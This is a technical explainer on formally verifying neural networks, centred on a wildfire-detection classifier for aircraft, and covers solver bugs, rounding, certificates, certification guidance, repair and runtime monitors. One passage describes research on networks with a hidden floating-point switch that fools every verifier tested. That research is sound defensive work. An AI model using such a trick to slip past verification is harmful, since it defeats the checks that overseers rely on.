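Another new benchmark, "isomorphic ACAS Xu", suggests that tools can also prove properties that compare two networks. Its name presumably comes from the VNN-LIB 2.0 keyword. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 queries, proving 46 and finding violations in 4, and PyRAT proved 40. If the queries do compare two networks, these results are encouraging for checking pairwise monotonicity. However, the queries have far fewer inputs and neurons than a query on two copies of an image classifier.

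Requirements about individual situations are often easier to judge than monotonicity. Cofer reports that the solver Marabou was used to check a different collision-avoidance network, from Boeing. The check showed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but does not turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance. The second behaviour is clearly wrong, and the engineers classed it as unintended.

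### Blood glucose

Devices that deliver insulin automatically to people with type 1 diabetes can use a network to predict blood glucose from recent glucose readings and insulin doses. Insulin lowers blood glucose, so an additional dose must not raise the prediction.

Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, checked this requirement on networks trained with patient data. Networks trained in the usual way violated it even though their predictions were accurate. The researchers also trained networks that satisfied it with little loss of accuracy.

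An accurate network can get the direction of insulin's effect on glucose wrong because people usually take insulin when they eat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 grams of carbohydrate raise a person's glucose by 48 units and one dose of insulin lowers it by 40. If the person always takes one dose per 12 grams, the records show glucose rising by 8 for each dose. A network that does not receive the size of the meal can predict these records perfectly by adding 8 for every dose. It would then predict that an extra dose without food raises glucose by 8, when the dose would lower it by 40.

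A solver can expose the fault by changing the insulin while keeping everything else in the window the same. Testing on more records of the same kind would not expose it, because insulin and meals go together in those records too. The fault is also dangerous in use, because a device that compares possible doses would choose more insulin to raise a low glucose level and so lower it further.

If the glucose history is fixed and only the size of one dose varies, the query has a single parameter, like the strength of a planted fire. The query becomes much harder if the requirement must hold for every history. Two hours of readings at five-minute intervals give 24 glucose values and 24 insulin values, and the solver must compare two copies of the network over all 48 values. The input region would also include histories no human body could produce, such as glucose jumping up and down every five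 minutes.

Because insulin has its own inputs, a developer can also build the requirement into the network. For a network with one hidden layer, an insulin dose $i$ and other inputs $x$, the prediction could be

$$y = c + \sum_k v_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k \cdot x - a_k i + d_k), \qquad v_k \ge 0,\ a_k \ge 0.$$

A larger dose can only lower the input to each ReLU, so it can never raise $y$, whatever the other weights $w_k$ are. The proof requires no solver and covers every history. The wildfire classifier has no separate input for fire strength, so its developers cannot restrict one set of weights in this way.

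## What a verdict proves and its worth as safety evidence

A solver's UNSAT answer concerns a network file and a query file. Before anyone can apply it to the detector on an aircraft, four conditions have to hold:

- The solver has no bug that affects the query.
- The aircraft's computer produces the scores that the solver's arithmetic implies, or scores close enough not to matter.
- The two files describe the right network and the intended requirement.
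- Any surrogate network in the query has a proven limit on its error over the whole region.

### Errors in the solver

A solver is sound if every property it reports as proven is true. Some tools are not designed to be sound. SobolBox reports UNSAT if the outputs at its sampled points suggest that the property holds. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound" in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues. In 2026, SobolBox still received credit for nine proofs on the cGAN benchmark, one more than α,β-CROWN, because no other tool refuted them. NNV also includes a statistical method for large networks, with only a probabilistic guarantee. Engineers should therefore record which method produced each answer.

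Even tools that compute guaranteed limits can contain bugs. The competition usually detects a false proof only if another tool finds a violation, which may not happen on hard queries. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from 2023 in which the solver Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of image classifiers and no tool found a violation. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

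In 2026, the tool ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 queries in that benchmark, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at this kind of network, or some of its reported proofs may be wrong. The scores can't be used to tell which, because no tool found a violation and the benchmark's designers had removed most of the queries that had one.

SoundnessBench exposes false proofs by planting violations in advance:

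1. Choose a random input, a label for it, and a box around it in which the network should keep that label.
2. Pick a point close to a corner of the box and give it a different label.
3. Train the network to misclassify this point by a narrow margin and to withstand attacks elsewhere in the box.
4. Attack the finished network with 1,000 gradient searches of 5,000 steps each, as well as other methods, and discard the query if any attack succeeds.

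The inputs that produce wrong answers then occupy a tiny part of the box. In one network, each input could change by up to 0.5, but a change of about 0.00026 was enough on average to correct the answer at a planted point.

Zhou and colleagues planted 206 of these violations in 26 small networks and tested four solvers. On two networks with average pooling, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported false proofs for all ten planted queries when they split on neurons. Both tools compute bounds with the same library, which wrongly treated pooling windows as always lying side by side. The library's developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs. Its developers suspect a fault in its connection to the optimisation program Gurobi but have not found the exact cause.

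The pooling error would not have affected the wildfire results, because the classifier uses max-pooling. But the error means that agreement between two tools is weak evidence if they share code.

The competition now includes a version of this benchmark. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, every query had a violation, so any UNSAT answer probably came from a bug. The 2026 version also contains true properties, which prevents developers from assuming that the answer is always SAT. These are the results for its 60 queries:

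| Tool | Proofs | Violations found | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |

A penalty means either a false proof or a missing or invalid counterexample, and the totals include both. In the whole regular track, α,β-CROWN received one penalty, against 3,164 answers the organisers accepted as correct, while NeuralSAT received 94 penalties.

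The wildfire project relied on α,β-CROWN alone. It could check the 1,134 monotonicity proofs with ExactLine, which uses a completely different method. It could also repeat a sample of the blur proofs with PyRAT, which gave no false proofs in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Most solvers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers. A computer rounds after each operation, so its result can depend on the number format and the order of the operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) illustrate this in *No Soundness in the Real World* with the number $2^{24} + 1$, or 16,777,217. Single precision cannot represent it, so the computer rounds it to $2^{24}$.

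Suppose that a detector's score for a certain fire is the result of the following sum, and that τ is 0.5:

| Order of calculation | Exact | Double precision | Single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $(2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A solver would correctly prove that the exact score is 1 and that the fire triggers an alert, but an aircraft computer that uses single precision and the first order would get 0 and miss the fire.

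Higher solver precision doesn't help, because it only confirms the exact value. Careful interval arithmetic can also fail. If the solver uses the second order, its lower and upper limits are both 1, and the deployed score of 0 lies outside them. Szász and colleagues show that interval limits cover the deployed result if the solver is given the order that produces the most extreme value. In practice, the order can change between runs when many operations run in parallel.

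Szász and colleagues then used such sums to build networks with a hidden switch. These networks behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave when the sums reveal a particular number format or order of operations. The switch misled every verifier they tested. They also discuss an earlier attack by Jia and Rinard (2021), which works only if the solver and the deployed network use different precision.

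A hidden switch requires an attacker, so it mainly concerns buyers who receive a trained network from a supplier. Other networks have only ordinary rounding errors, which matter when a score is close to its limit. In the wildfire classifier's first layer, each output is the sum of 18 products and a constant. In single precision, the rounding error of such a sum is at most about a millionth of the sum of its terms' absolute values. If those absolute values add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.0001. Later layers add their own errors and may magnify earlier ones.

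Let η now bound the difference between the deployed and exact scores anywhere in the region. For persistent detection, the engineer can prove that the exact score is at least τ + η, which guarantees that the deployed score is at least τ. Anchored monotonicity cannot be proved with such a margin, because the baseline fire's score equals the baseline. A proof of it therefore guarantees only that the deployed score is never more than 2η below the deployed baseline.

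Comparing the two scores on test images estimates η but doesn't establish a guaranteed limit on it. The limit is easier to establish if the developers fix the hardware, the number format and the order of operations. Szász and colleagues also point to fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known bound, as a promising way to prove properties of deployed networks.

### The files that the solver reads

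Sample tests of the composed network should catch mistakes in the planting layer, but two tools may still interpret the same query differently. Ladner and colleagues explain that VNN-LIB 1.0 had no well-defined syntax or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers, which should make such differences rarer.

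The network may change after the proof. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note that developers train networks on powerful machines, whereas an aircraft runs them on computers with limited resources, and that moving a network from one to the other can introduce subtle discrepancies. The engineer should therefore verify the version that will run on the aircraft, after any compression or conversion.

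### Proofs that another program can check

Some solvers can produce a certificate, which is a record of the proof that a smaller, independent program can check. The invented network with the score

$$y = 3 - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 2) + 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 2.5)$$

shows what a certificate might contain. A solver proved that its score is at least 0.5 for strengths from 1 to 4 by splitting the range at 2.5. The certificate needs both cases and a multiplier for each:

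- **Strengths of at least 2.5.** The score is $4s - 9$. Multiplying $s \ge 2.5$ by 4 gives $4s \ge 10$, so the score is at least 1.
- **Strengths of at most 2.5.** The score is at least $3 - 4(s - 1)/3$. Multiplying $s \le 2.5$ by 4/3 gives $4s/3 \le 10/3$, so the score is again at least 1.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover the whole range, that each straight line is on the correct side of its ReLU, and that the arithmetic is right. These checks do not depend on how the solver found the split or the multipliers. The checker can also use exact fractions, so rounding errors in the solver no longer matter.

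Certificates can be large because they need multipliers for every case the solver settled. For a wildfire query with 10,000 cases, storing one eight-byte number per case for each of the classifier's 39,552 internal values would take about 3.2 gigabytes. A format that leaves out zeros would take less space. Checking also takes time, because the checker has to process every case and calculating with exact fractions is slower than the arithmetic on a graphics card.

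Requiring proofs also narrows the choice of solvers. Zhou and colleagues note that proof production is tied to a specific solver and can't be used to check most others. The competition does not require certificates, although Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal. They give no figures for the overhead. Even a checked certificate applies to the network in exact arithmetic, so the developers still have to account for rounding on the aircraft.

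### Validating a counterexample

An engineer can check a SAT answer without trusting the solver, in three steps:

1. Confirm that the input lies within the region exactly as the query defines it.
2. Run the input through the deployed network, on the deployed hardware, and compare the score with the requirement.
3. Ask whether a real sensor could produce the input.

For a fire planted in a recorded background, the third step mostly concerns the fire pattern. The engineer should also compare the fall in the score with the variation that sensor noise causes, since a fall much smaller than that variation may have no practical effect. If the input fails any of the three checks, the property remains unproven, and the engineer should record the query as undecided.

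The competition changed how it checks counterexamples in 2026. Until then, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the query's limits by up to a small fixed amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could make two contradictory answers both correct. For example, the toy classifier with weight 1 never scores below the baseline of 0.5 for strengths from 1 to 2, so a tool that reports a proof is right. But a fire of strength 2.0001 scores 0.4999. If the rules allow an input to exceed its limit by 0.0001, a tool that reports this fire as a violation is also right.

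The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on inputs, so the fire of strength 2.0001 no longer counts. They still allow a tolerance of 0.0001 on outputs, but only for a separate category of borderline cases, which cannot overrule a proof. A fire of strength 2 in the toy example would be borderline, because it scores exactly 0.5 and the query requires a score below 0.5.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime, which recomputes the outputs, also rounds, so a borderline result could change on another machine. The competition needs a common reference for all tools, but the wildfire project should recompute the outputs on the aircraft's own computer.

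### From recorded backgrounds to new ones

Even if all four conditions hold, each wildfire proof covers one recorded background. Statistics can estimate how often the property would hold on new backgrounds. If a solver proves the property on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ backgrounds, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the share it could prove among all such scenes is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1 - \hat p)}{n}}.$$

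For detection under blur, the solver proved the property for 548 of 2,011 queries (27.25%, with an interval from 25.3% to 29.2%). The same formula gives 9.2% to 11.9% for the share with a violation that the solver can find. The property may be true or false wherever the solver timed out, so it could hold on about 25% to 91% of scenes. Most of this uncertainty comes from the timeouts, so running the same queries on more backgrounds would barely reduce it.

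The formula assumes independent random samples of the scenes the aircraft will encounter, but crops from the same flight are not independent. If each flight contributes $m$ crops and the results within a flight have a correlation of $r$, the effective number of backgrounds is roughly

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)r}.$$

Suppose the recordings came from 20 flights with about 100 crops each, and that $r$ is 0.2. The 2,011 backgrounds would then be equivalent to about 97 independent ones, and the interval for monotonicity would widen from 54.2–58.6% to 46.5–66.3%. This correction does not help if the aircraft moves to a different kind of terrain, because recordings of dry scrubland, however many, may be a poor guide to snow-covered forest.

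Even if the solver had proven monotonicity on all 2,011 backgrounds, up to about 0.15% of scenes could still have a violation, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require proofs on about three million independent backgrounds. At the project's average of 226 seconds per query, the solver would need about eight days on 1,000 processors, so collecting the recordings would probably be harder than running the proofs.

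Testing one random fire strength per background would produce an interval of the same width, but it would estimate the share of individual fires that pass instead of the share of backgrounds that pass at every strength.

### What aviation guidance asks for

EASA's guidance centres on learning assurance, which means showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the network meets its requirements and works on new data. The *MLEAP Final Report*, which a consortium led by industry and testing organisations wrote for EASA in 2024, describes a W-shaped process that adds steps for managing data, training and checking the network to the usual V-shaped sequence of design and testing. The network's robustness and stability are checked after training and again after developers convert it for the aircraft.

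Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the objectives in EASA's concept papers, the latest of which dates from March 2024. Proofs like those for the wildfire classifier would help with some of them:

| What the applicant has to show | How proofs on recorded backgrounds could help |
|---|---|
| Performance on independent data that reflect real operation | very little |
| Numerical limits on errors on new data | as supporting evidence |
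| No loss of quality when converting the network for the aircraft | only if the solver checks the converted version |
| Resilience to small changes and noise | directly, for the changes in the query |

Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal methods among the techniques that are still being explored but could become accepted ways of meeting such objectives. In the ForMuLA project, EASA likewise concluded that formal methods are useful but that the tools are not yet scalable enough.

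EASA uses "robustness" broadly, for behaviour under many kinds of changed input, including rare situations, outliers and data unlike the training set, so a proof of local robustness covers only a small part of it. The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) gives a methodology for assessing neural network robustness with formal methods. It can help an engineer organise the assessment, but the engineer still has to define physical requirements such as monotonicity in fire strength.

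The aviation industry is also developing its own machine-learning standard, known as ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, SAE's European counterpart. It covers everything from data to the integration of the trained network. Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing before the end of 2025, expected the first release in mid-2026. They report that it would apply only to assurance levels C and D, which cover functions whose failures are less serious, and that the working group had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA also intended to exclude A and B at first. These limits are more cautious than Cofer's 2023 view that networks with a few well-defined inputs could already aim for the strictest level.

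EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would each have to recognise the published standard before it became an accepted route to approval. EASA was concerned about the timetable, and the FAA objected that the draft focused too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. A developer planning an approval in late 2026 should check whether the standard has been published and whether the relevant regulator accepts it.

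In the meantime, the FAA assesses individual applications. It has already agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the evidence as test results and information about the network's design, intended use and training, and mention no formal proof. The function was at level D, so little can be inferred from this case about what the FAA would want for a more critical one.

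### Proofs in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Formal proofs are attractive as evidence partly because coverage, a standard measure of how much of the code software tests run, does not work for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every neuron takes part in processing every input, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage without revealing much about the network.

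Proofs also protect against failures that barely affect an average. Suppose the classifier misses fires only when the sensor's blur is unusually wide. Random tests across all permitted blur widths might show a very low miss rate, but one sensor may have that blur permanently, and the aircraft carrying it would repeatedly miss such fires. A proof of detection under blur covers every sensor within the manufacturing range. The wildfire developers had already tested planted fires under random conditions, and the solver still found violations on 212 backgrounds.

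Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that verifying a network on its own answers too narrow a question. It can overlook risks that arise when the network interacts with the rest of the system. They recommend analysing the whole system as well as the network and using statistical guarantees to connect the two. Their measure of reliability is the probability of failure on a random demand:

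$$\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{N(x) \ne f(x)\}\,O(x).$$

Here $N(x)$ is the network's answer, $f(x)$ is the correct one, and $O(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ occurs in operation. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one.

The wildfire results show how loosely a set of proofs can bound the probability of a miss. If the solver can prove detection under blur on at least 25.3% of scenes, the classifier might still miss fires on the other 74.7%. The proofs alone therefore give an upper limit of 74.7% on the probability of a miss, even if the true figure is tiny. If 3,000 random tests matched real operation and produced no misses, they would give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.1%.

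Bensalem and colleagues also doubted that formal methods could handle realistic networks. That objection is weaker now, at least for small networks and narrow queries, because the solver answered every wildfire query on monotonicity. But their objection about scope would remain even with a faster solver, because no proof about the classifier covers a fire that the candidate network fails to crop.

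A safety case can still use the blur proofs to support a limited claim. On the 548 proven backgrounds, the tested version of the classifier detects every fire within the stated ranges of position, blur and intensity if the crop is centred correctly and the four conditions hold. The developers would need separate evidence on how often the candidate network supplies a correctly centred crop and how well the recordings represent the terrain where the aircraft will fly.

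## Responding to counterexamples and timeouts

After a verification run, the developers must decide how to handle the violations and timeouts. Some violations mean missed fires, while others are small drops in the score that don't change any alert. A timeout may come from the query, the solver or the network.

### Deciding what a violation calls for

1. Validate the counterexample on the deployed network.
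2. Find the lowest score in the region, because the solver stops at the first violation it finds.
3. Check whether the score crosses τ.
4. Compare the violations across backgrounds and look for a shared cause.
5. Choose a remedy, then rerun every query, including those that ended in a proof.

For fire strength, ExactLine lists every straight segment of the score, so the lowest score is at a segment's endpoint. For blur, the engineer can bound the lowest score by repeating the query with lower thresholds. If the solver finds a fire that scores below τ − 0.1 but proves that none scores below τ − 0.2, the worst shortfall is between 0.1 and 0.2.

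A monotonicity violation is urgent if the baseline fire reaches τ and a stronger one does not. If every score stays above τ, the system still reports all the fires, and the developers can accept the drop in score as long as nobody raises τ. If the baseline fire itself scores below τ, the developers should first ask whether the system needs to detect fires that weak.

The engineer can look for a shared cause by comparing the violating backgrounds with the proven ones. If a road crosses the centre of 30% of the violating backgrounds but only 5% of the proven ones, for example, the engineer can edit the road out of several images and rerun the queries. ExactLine also shows which neuron switches at the point where the score starts to fall. If the same few neurons are responsible on hundreds of backgrounds, a small change to their weights may be enough, but retraining is more promising if the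 neurons differ from one background to the next.

### Retraining on counterexamples

The developers of the wildfire detection system already use violations to choose new training samples and retrain, but the 2026 *veriFIRE* paper doesn't show how many violations this removes.

Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, measured the effect of training on counterexamples in small networks for tasks such as predicting house prices. For each training example, their tool, COMET, varies the inputs that should have a monotone effect and finds the values that most violate this monotonicity. It adds these counterexamples to the training data and repeats the search as training continues. This reduced the number of counterexamples on test data by 62% on average, but to zero only in some cases. Accuracy did not fall, and in a house-price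 task where a higher crime rate should lower the price, the mean squared error dropped from 14.37 to 11.66.

In classification tasks, COMET gives a counterexample the same label as the original example. In tasks with a numerical output, it labels the original and its counterexamples with the average of their predictions. Averaging would be a mistake for a fire detector. In the toy classifier with weight 1.2, the baseline fire scores 0.5 and the fire twice as strong scores 0.3. Training both towards 0.4 would restore the order partly by making the weaker fire harder to detect. Labelling both as fires pushes both scores up instead.

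Retraining can change every weight, so the earlier proofs do not apply to the retrained network. To measure progress, the developers also need backgrounds from flights that supplied neither training data nor counterexamples. If violations became less common only on the backgrounds used for retraining, the network might have memorised those backgrounds.

### Changing weights with a guarantee

Network repair slightly changes the weights so that the network gives acceptable outputs on a chosen set of inputs. Wurm points out that the change must be small enough for the rest of the safety case to remain valid.

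In *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, Refaeli and Katz (2021), who also work on the wildfire project, used a verifier to search for the smallest change to a network's weights that would correct chosen errors. In 2,000 trials on a small digit classifier, accuracy averaged 94% after they corrected one misclassified digit. In another 2,000 trials, in which they corrected two digits, it averaged 92% but fell as low as 31%. A small change to the weights can therefore greatly alter the network's behaviour, and the guarantee covers only the corrected digits.

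Repairs are hard to compute because a weight in an early layer affects both the slope of the output and the points where neurons switch on or off. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) separates these effects by using two copies of the network. One copy keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on, while the other computes the output and can be changed. The output then depends linearly on changes to any one layer, so a linear program can find the smallest repair in that layer or prove that none exists.

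The toy classifier is simple enough to repair in its last layer without a second copy. Its score is

$$v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 0.5) - v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2s - 3),$$

with $v_1 = 1$ and $v_2 = 1.2$. The score is $0.5v_1$ at $s = 1$ and $1.5v_1 - v_2$ at $s = 2$, so anchored monotonicity requires $v_1 \ge v_2$. Lowering $v_2$ to 1 satisfies this, but it also weakens the term that counts against hot roofs. Suppose a warm roof gives the pixel values (2, 4.5). Its score rises from 0.4 to 0.5, so with τ = 0.45 the repair has created a false alarm.

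Sotoudeh and Thakur tested their method on straight lines between a clean digit and the same digit in fog, requiring every image along a line to keep its label. These lines resemble planted fires, because a single number controls the amount of fog. The original network classified 96.5% of clean test digits and 19.5% of foggy ones correctly. They compared repair with fine-tuning, which is further ordinary training on sampled images. With 100 lines, the results were:

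| Method | Accuracy lost on clean digits (percentage points) | Accuracy gained on new foggy digits (percentage points) | Guarantee for every point on the 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of the second layer | 2.4 | 42.9 | yes |
| Repair of the third layer | 5.9 | 46.0 | yes |
| Fine-tuning, first settings | 31.4 | 37.7 | no |
| Fine-tuning, second settings | 3.2 | 60.0 | no |

With good settings, fine-tuning did better than repair on new foggy digits and lost little accuracy on clean ones, so the main advantage of repair is its guarantee.

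The same approach could, in principle, repair the wildfire classifier along all 877 lines with a monotonicity violation. The linear program could also include the 1,134 lines where the solver proved the property, so that the repair doesn't break it there. The program would need constraints at both ends of every straight piece, because the repaired score can jump at a break. The second copy makes the network slower. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, measured 0.35 seconds for 10,000 digits with the second copy and 0.2 seconds without it.

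Tao and colleagues avoid the second copy by adding constraints that fix which neurons are on at the repaired inputs. In 102 seconds, they repaired an ACAS Xu network to satisfy five safety properties over its whole valid input space. The method must list the corners of each region. A line has two corners and a box with four parameters has 16, but a box with 16 varying pixels has 65,536. Repairs of that size took more than three and a half hours. The loss of accuracy depends on the type of network. Correcting 100 foggy digits lowered the accuracy of ReLU networks on clean digits by between 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points, but a similar repair lowered the accuracy of a network with GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, by 42 points.

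A lookup table that overrides the network's answer for the listed images didn't reduce accuracy, but it didn't help with any other foggy digit either. On an aircraft, such a table would be almost useless, because the same background never recurs pixel for pixel.

For a region with several parameters, an engineer could adapt a method from *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026). The method bounds the numbers entering the last layer over all inputs that count as similar, then searches for the smallest change to that layer that makes the property hold for every value within the bounds. For the wildfire blur property, the engineer would bound 256 numbers and require the worst case to reach τ. Loose bounds would force a larger change and probably cause more false alarms.

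As Wurm notes, repair tools search over continuous weights and round them afterwards, so the developers should verify the repaired network again after rounding.

### Networks that are monotone by construction

Developers can guarantee monotonicity in a few physical inputs, as they can with insulin dose, by restricting the signs of the weights on every path from those inputs to the output. If the output must not fall as an input rises, keeping those weights zero or positive is enough.

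The loss of accuracy from building in monotonicity varies widely. Sivaraman and colleagues tested min-max networks, which compute several monotone weighted sums, take the largest in each group and output the smallest of these. These networks were 75% accurate on a heart-disease task, compared with 85% for an unrestricted network. When predicting house prices from data that included the number of rooms, they had an error of 30.88, compared with the unrestricted network's 14.37. Deep lattice networks, a more flexible monotone design, matched the unrestricted network on heart disease and came close on house prices, with an error of 15.93. But when they predicted fuel economy with car weight as the monotone input, their error was 16.77, compared with the unrestricted network's 9.33.

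Non-negative weights do not suit raw pixels. Suppose a fire gives a centre pixel of 5 and a neighbour of 1, while a hot roof gives 6 for both. A detector that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{centre} - \text{neighbour})$ scores the fire at 4 and the roof at 0. With only non-negative weights, the roof would score at least as high as the fire because both its pixels are brighter, so any threshold that detects the fire would also report the roof.

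Another design limits the slope of an ordinary network $g$ and adds a linear term. If $g$ never falls by more than λ per unit of fire strength, then $g(s) + \lambda s$ never falls. In the toy with weight 1.2, the steepest fall is 1.4 per unit, so adding $1.4s$ is enough. For images, the added term can follow the fire pattern $t$:

$$f(x) = g(x) + L\,\frac{t \cdot x}{\|t\|}.$$

Here $L$ is the most $g$ can change per unit of distance between two images. Developers can enforce this limit during training by restricting how far each layer can push two inputs apart. Strengthening the fire by $h$ moves the image a distance of $h\|t\|$, so $g$ can fall by at most $Lh\|t\|$, which is exactly how much the added term rises. The score therefore satisfies pairwise monotonicity for this pattern on every background. A bright neighbour can still lower the score, because $g$ can fall faster than the added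 term rises in any direction other than that of $t$.

The fire pattern changes with blur and position. A steeper linear term could cover a range of patterns, but it would also prevent the score from falling for any roof with a similar heat pattern. The developers would have to train such a classifier to find out how much accuracy it loses.

### Enforcing the order at run time

If the developers cannot change the network, they can change how the system uses its scores. COMET does this by replacing each prediction with the highest one for any lower value of the monotone input, with the other inputs unchanged. For a fire of strength $s$ and a lowest strength $s_0$, the new score would be

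$$f_{\mathrm{up}}(s) = \max_{s_0 \le s' \le s} f(s').$$

In the toy example with weight 1 and τ = 0.8, a fire of strength 2 scores 0.5. A fire of strength 1.5 scores 1.0, so the system would also use 1.0 for the stronger fire and issue an alert. Sivaraman and colleagues found that using the highest prediction in this way hardly affected accuracy, but searching for it added as much as a few seconds to each prediction. An airborne system could evaluate a few intensities instead, but it might miss a higher score between them.

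COMET can do this because the monotone quantity, such as the number of rooms, is an input to the network. The wildfire classifier receives only the image $b + st$, and many combinations of background $b$ and strength $s$ produce the same image. The system can subtract part of the fire pattern $t$ without either value, but the image does not determine how much it should subtract. If it subtracts at most a quarter of the unit pattern, the new score in the toy example is 1.0 at strength 1.5 and 0.75 at strength 2, so the stronger fire still scores lower. If it subtracts without limit, it restores the order but eventually scores images with less heat than the real background, and such images may never occur.

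False alarms also become more likely. With weight 1, the warm roof scores 0.5, but subtracting a quarter of the fire pattern raises the roof's score to 0.75. The earlier frame can't replace the missing background either, because sunlight and viewing angle may have changed since then.

A simpler rule keeps an alert active at a location once the system has raised it there, even if the score later falls below τ. This rule needs no knowledge of the background and gives the clients part of what they wanted. However, it does not help with a fire that is already strong when the aircraft arrives, and it makes false alarms last longer.

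### Reducing timeouts

For a timeout, the engineer can start with changes that leave the network's function as it is:

1. **Split the parameter range.** Halving all four blur parameters gives 16 smaller queries. If the solver proves 13 of them, the engineer can state which conditions remain undecided. With the same four-hour limit for each piece, the 1,251 undecided backgrounds could take about 80,000 GPU-hours, so it makes sense to try this on a sample first.
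2. **Tighten the physical limits.** If the manufacturer measures the blur width of each sensor, the engineer can verify a narrow range for a particular aircraft. Narrowing the range without such evidence only weakens the claim.
3. **Change the solver or its settings.** Options include a longer time limit, a different splitting rule or another tool. α,β-CROWN can calculate in 32-bit or 64-bit precision, according to Ladner and colleagues, and the higher precision may help when rounding leaves a bound just short of the requirement.
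4. **Simplify the network.** The wildfire classifier contains rescaling steps whose constants the engineer can merge into the next layer without changing the function. Removing neurons produces a different network, which needs new accuracy tests.

If a query still times out, the engineer should report it as undecided, with the time limit and the best lower bound on the score. A bound of τ − 0.01 suggests a little more work might finish the proof, whereas τ − 5 suggests the method is a poor fit.

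The developers can also train the network to be easier to verify. Certified training computes bounds on the network's outputs over a region around each training example and penalises the network when the worst case within those bounds is wrong. The network then learns weights for which simple bounds are tight. For the wildfire classifier, each region could be a small range of positions, blur widths and intensities on one background.

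This can reduce accuracy, especially when the network has to withstand large changes. The wildfire classifier may lose less accuracy because only four parameters vary, but the project has not published a test of this.

### Monitoring the verified range in flight

A runtime monitor checks each input or the network's response to it while the system runs. For the wildfire detector, it could check that pixel values are within the sensor's normal range and that the frames are aligned. It cannot confirm that a solver has verified the current background, because almost every new image differs from every recorded one. At best, it can estimate how similar the new image is to the recordings.

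A high score is not evidence that an input resembles the training data. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained to read digits. The network classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability above 95%.

Their tutorial describes monitors that check the network's internal neuron activations instead. One records which neurons in a layer are on for each training image and raises a warning if a new image produces a combination it hasn't recorded. Developers can make it less sensitive by also accepting combinations that differ from a recorded one in only a few neurons. Another monitor measures how far the neurons' values are from their usual distribution, accounting for how the values normally vary together. *Prophecy* (2025) uses rules about neuron activations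 to predict whether a particular output is correct. None of these methods proves that an unflagged image is safe.

A more direct check on monotonicity is the slope of the score along the fire pattern, which the system can compute from the current image without knowing the background or the fire's strength. In the toy example with weight 1, the slope at strength 1.7 is −1, so a slightly stronger fire would score lower. The system must assume a fire pattern, and the check applies only to the linear piece of the score that contains the current image.

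The developers also have to decide what happens after a warning. The system could pass the crop to a human operator or a second detector, but the number of warnings has to be manageable. If the candidate network supplies ten crops per second and the monitor flags 1% of them, an operator would receive a warning every ten seconds on average.
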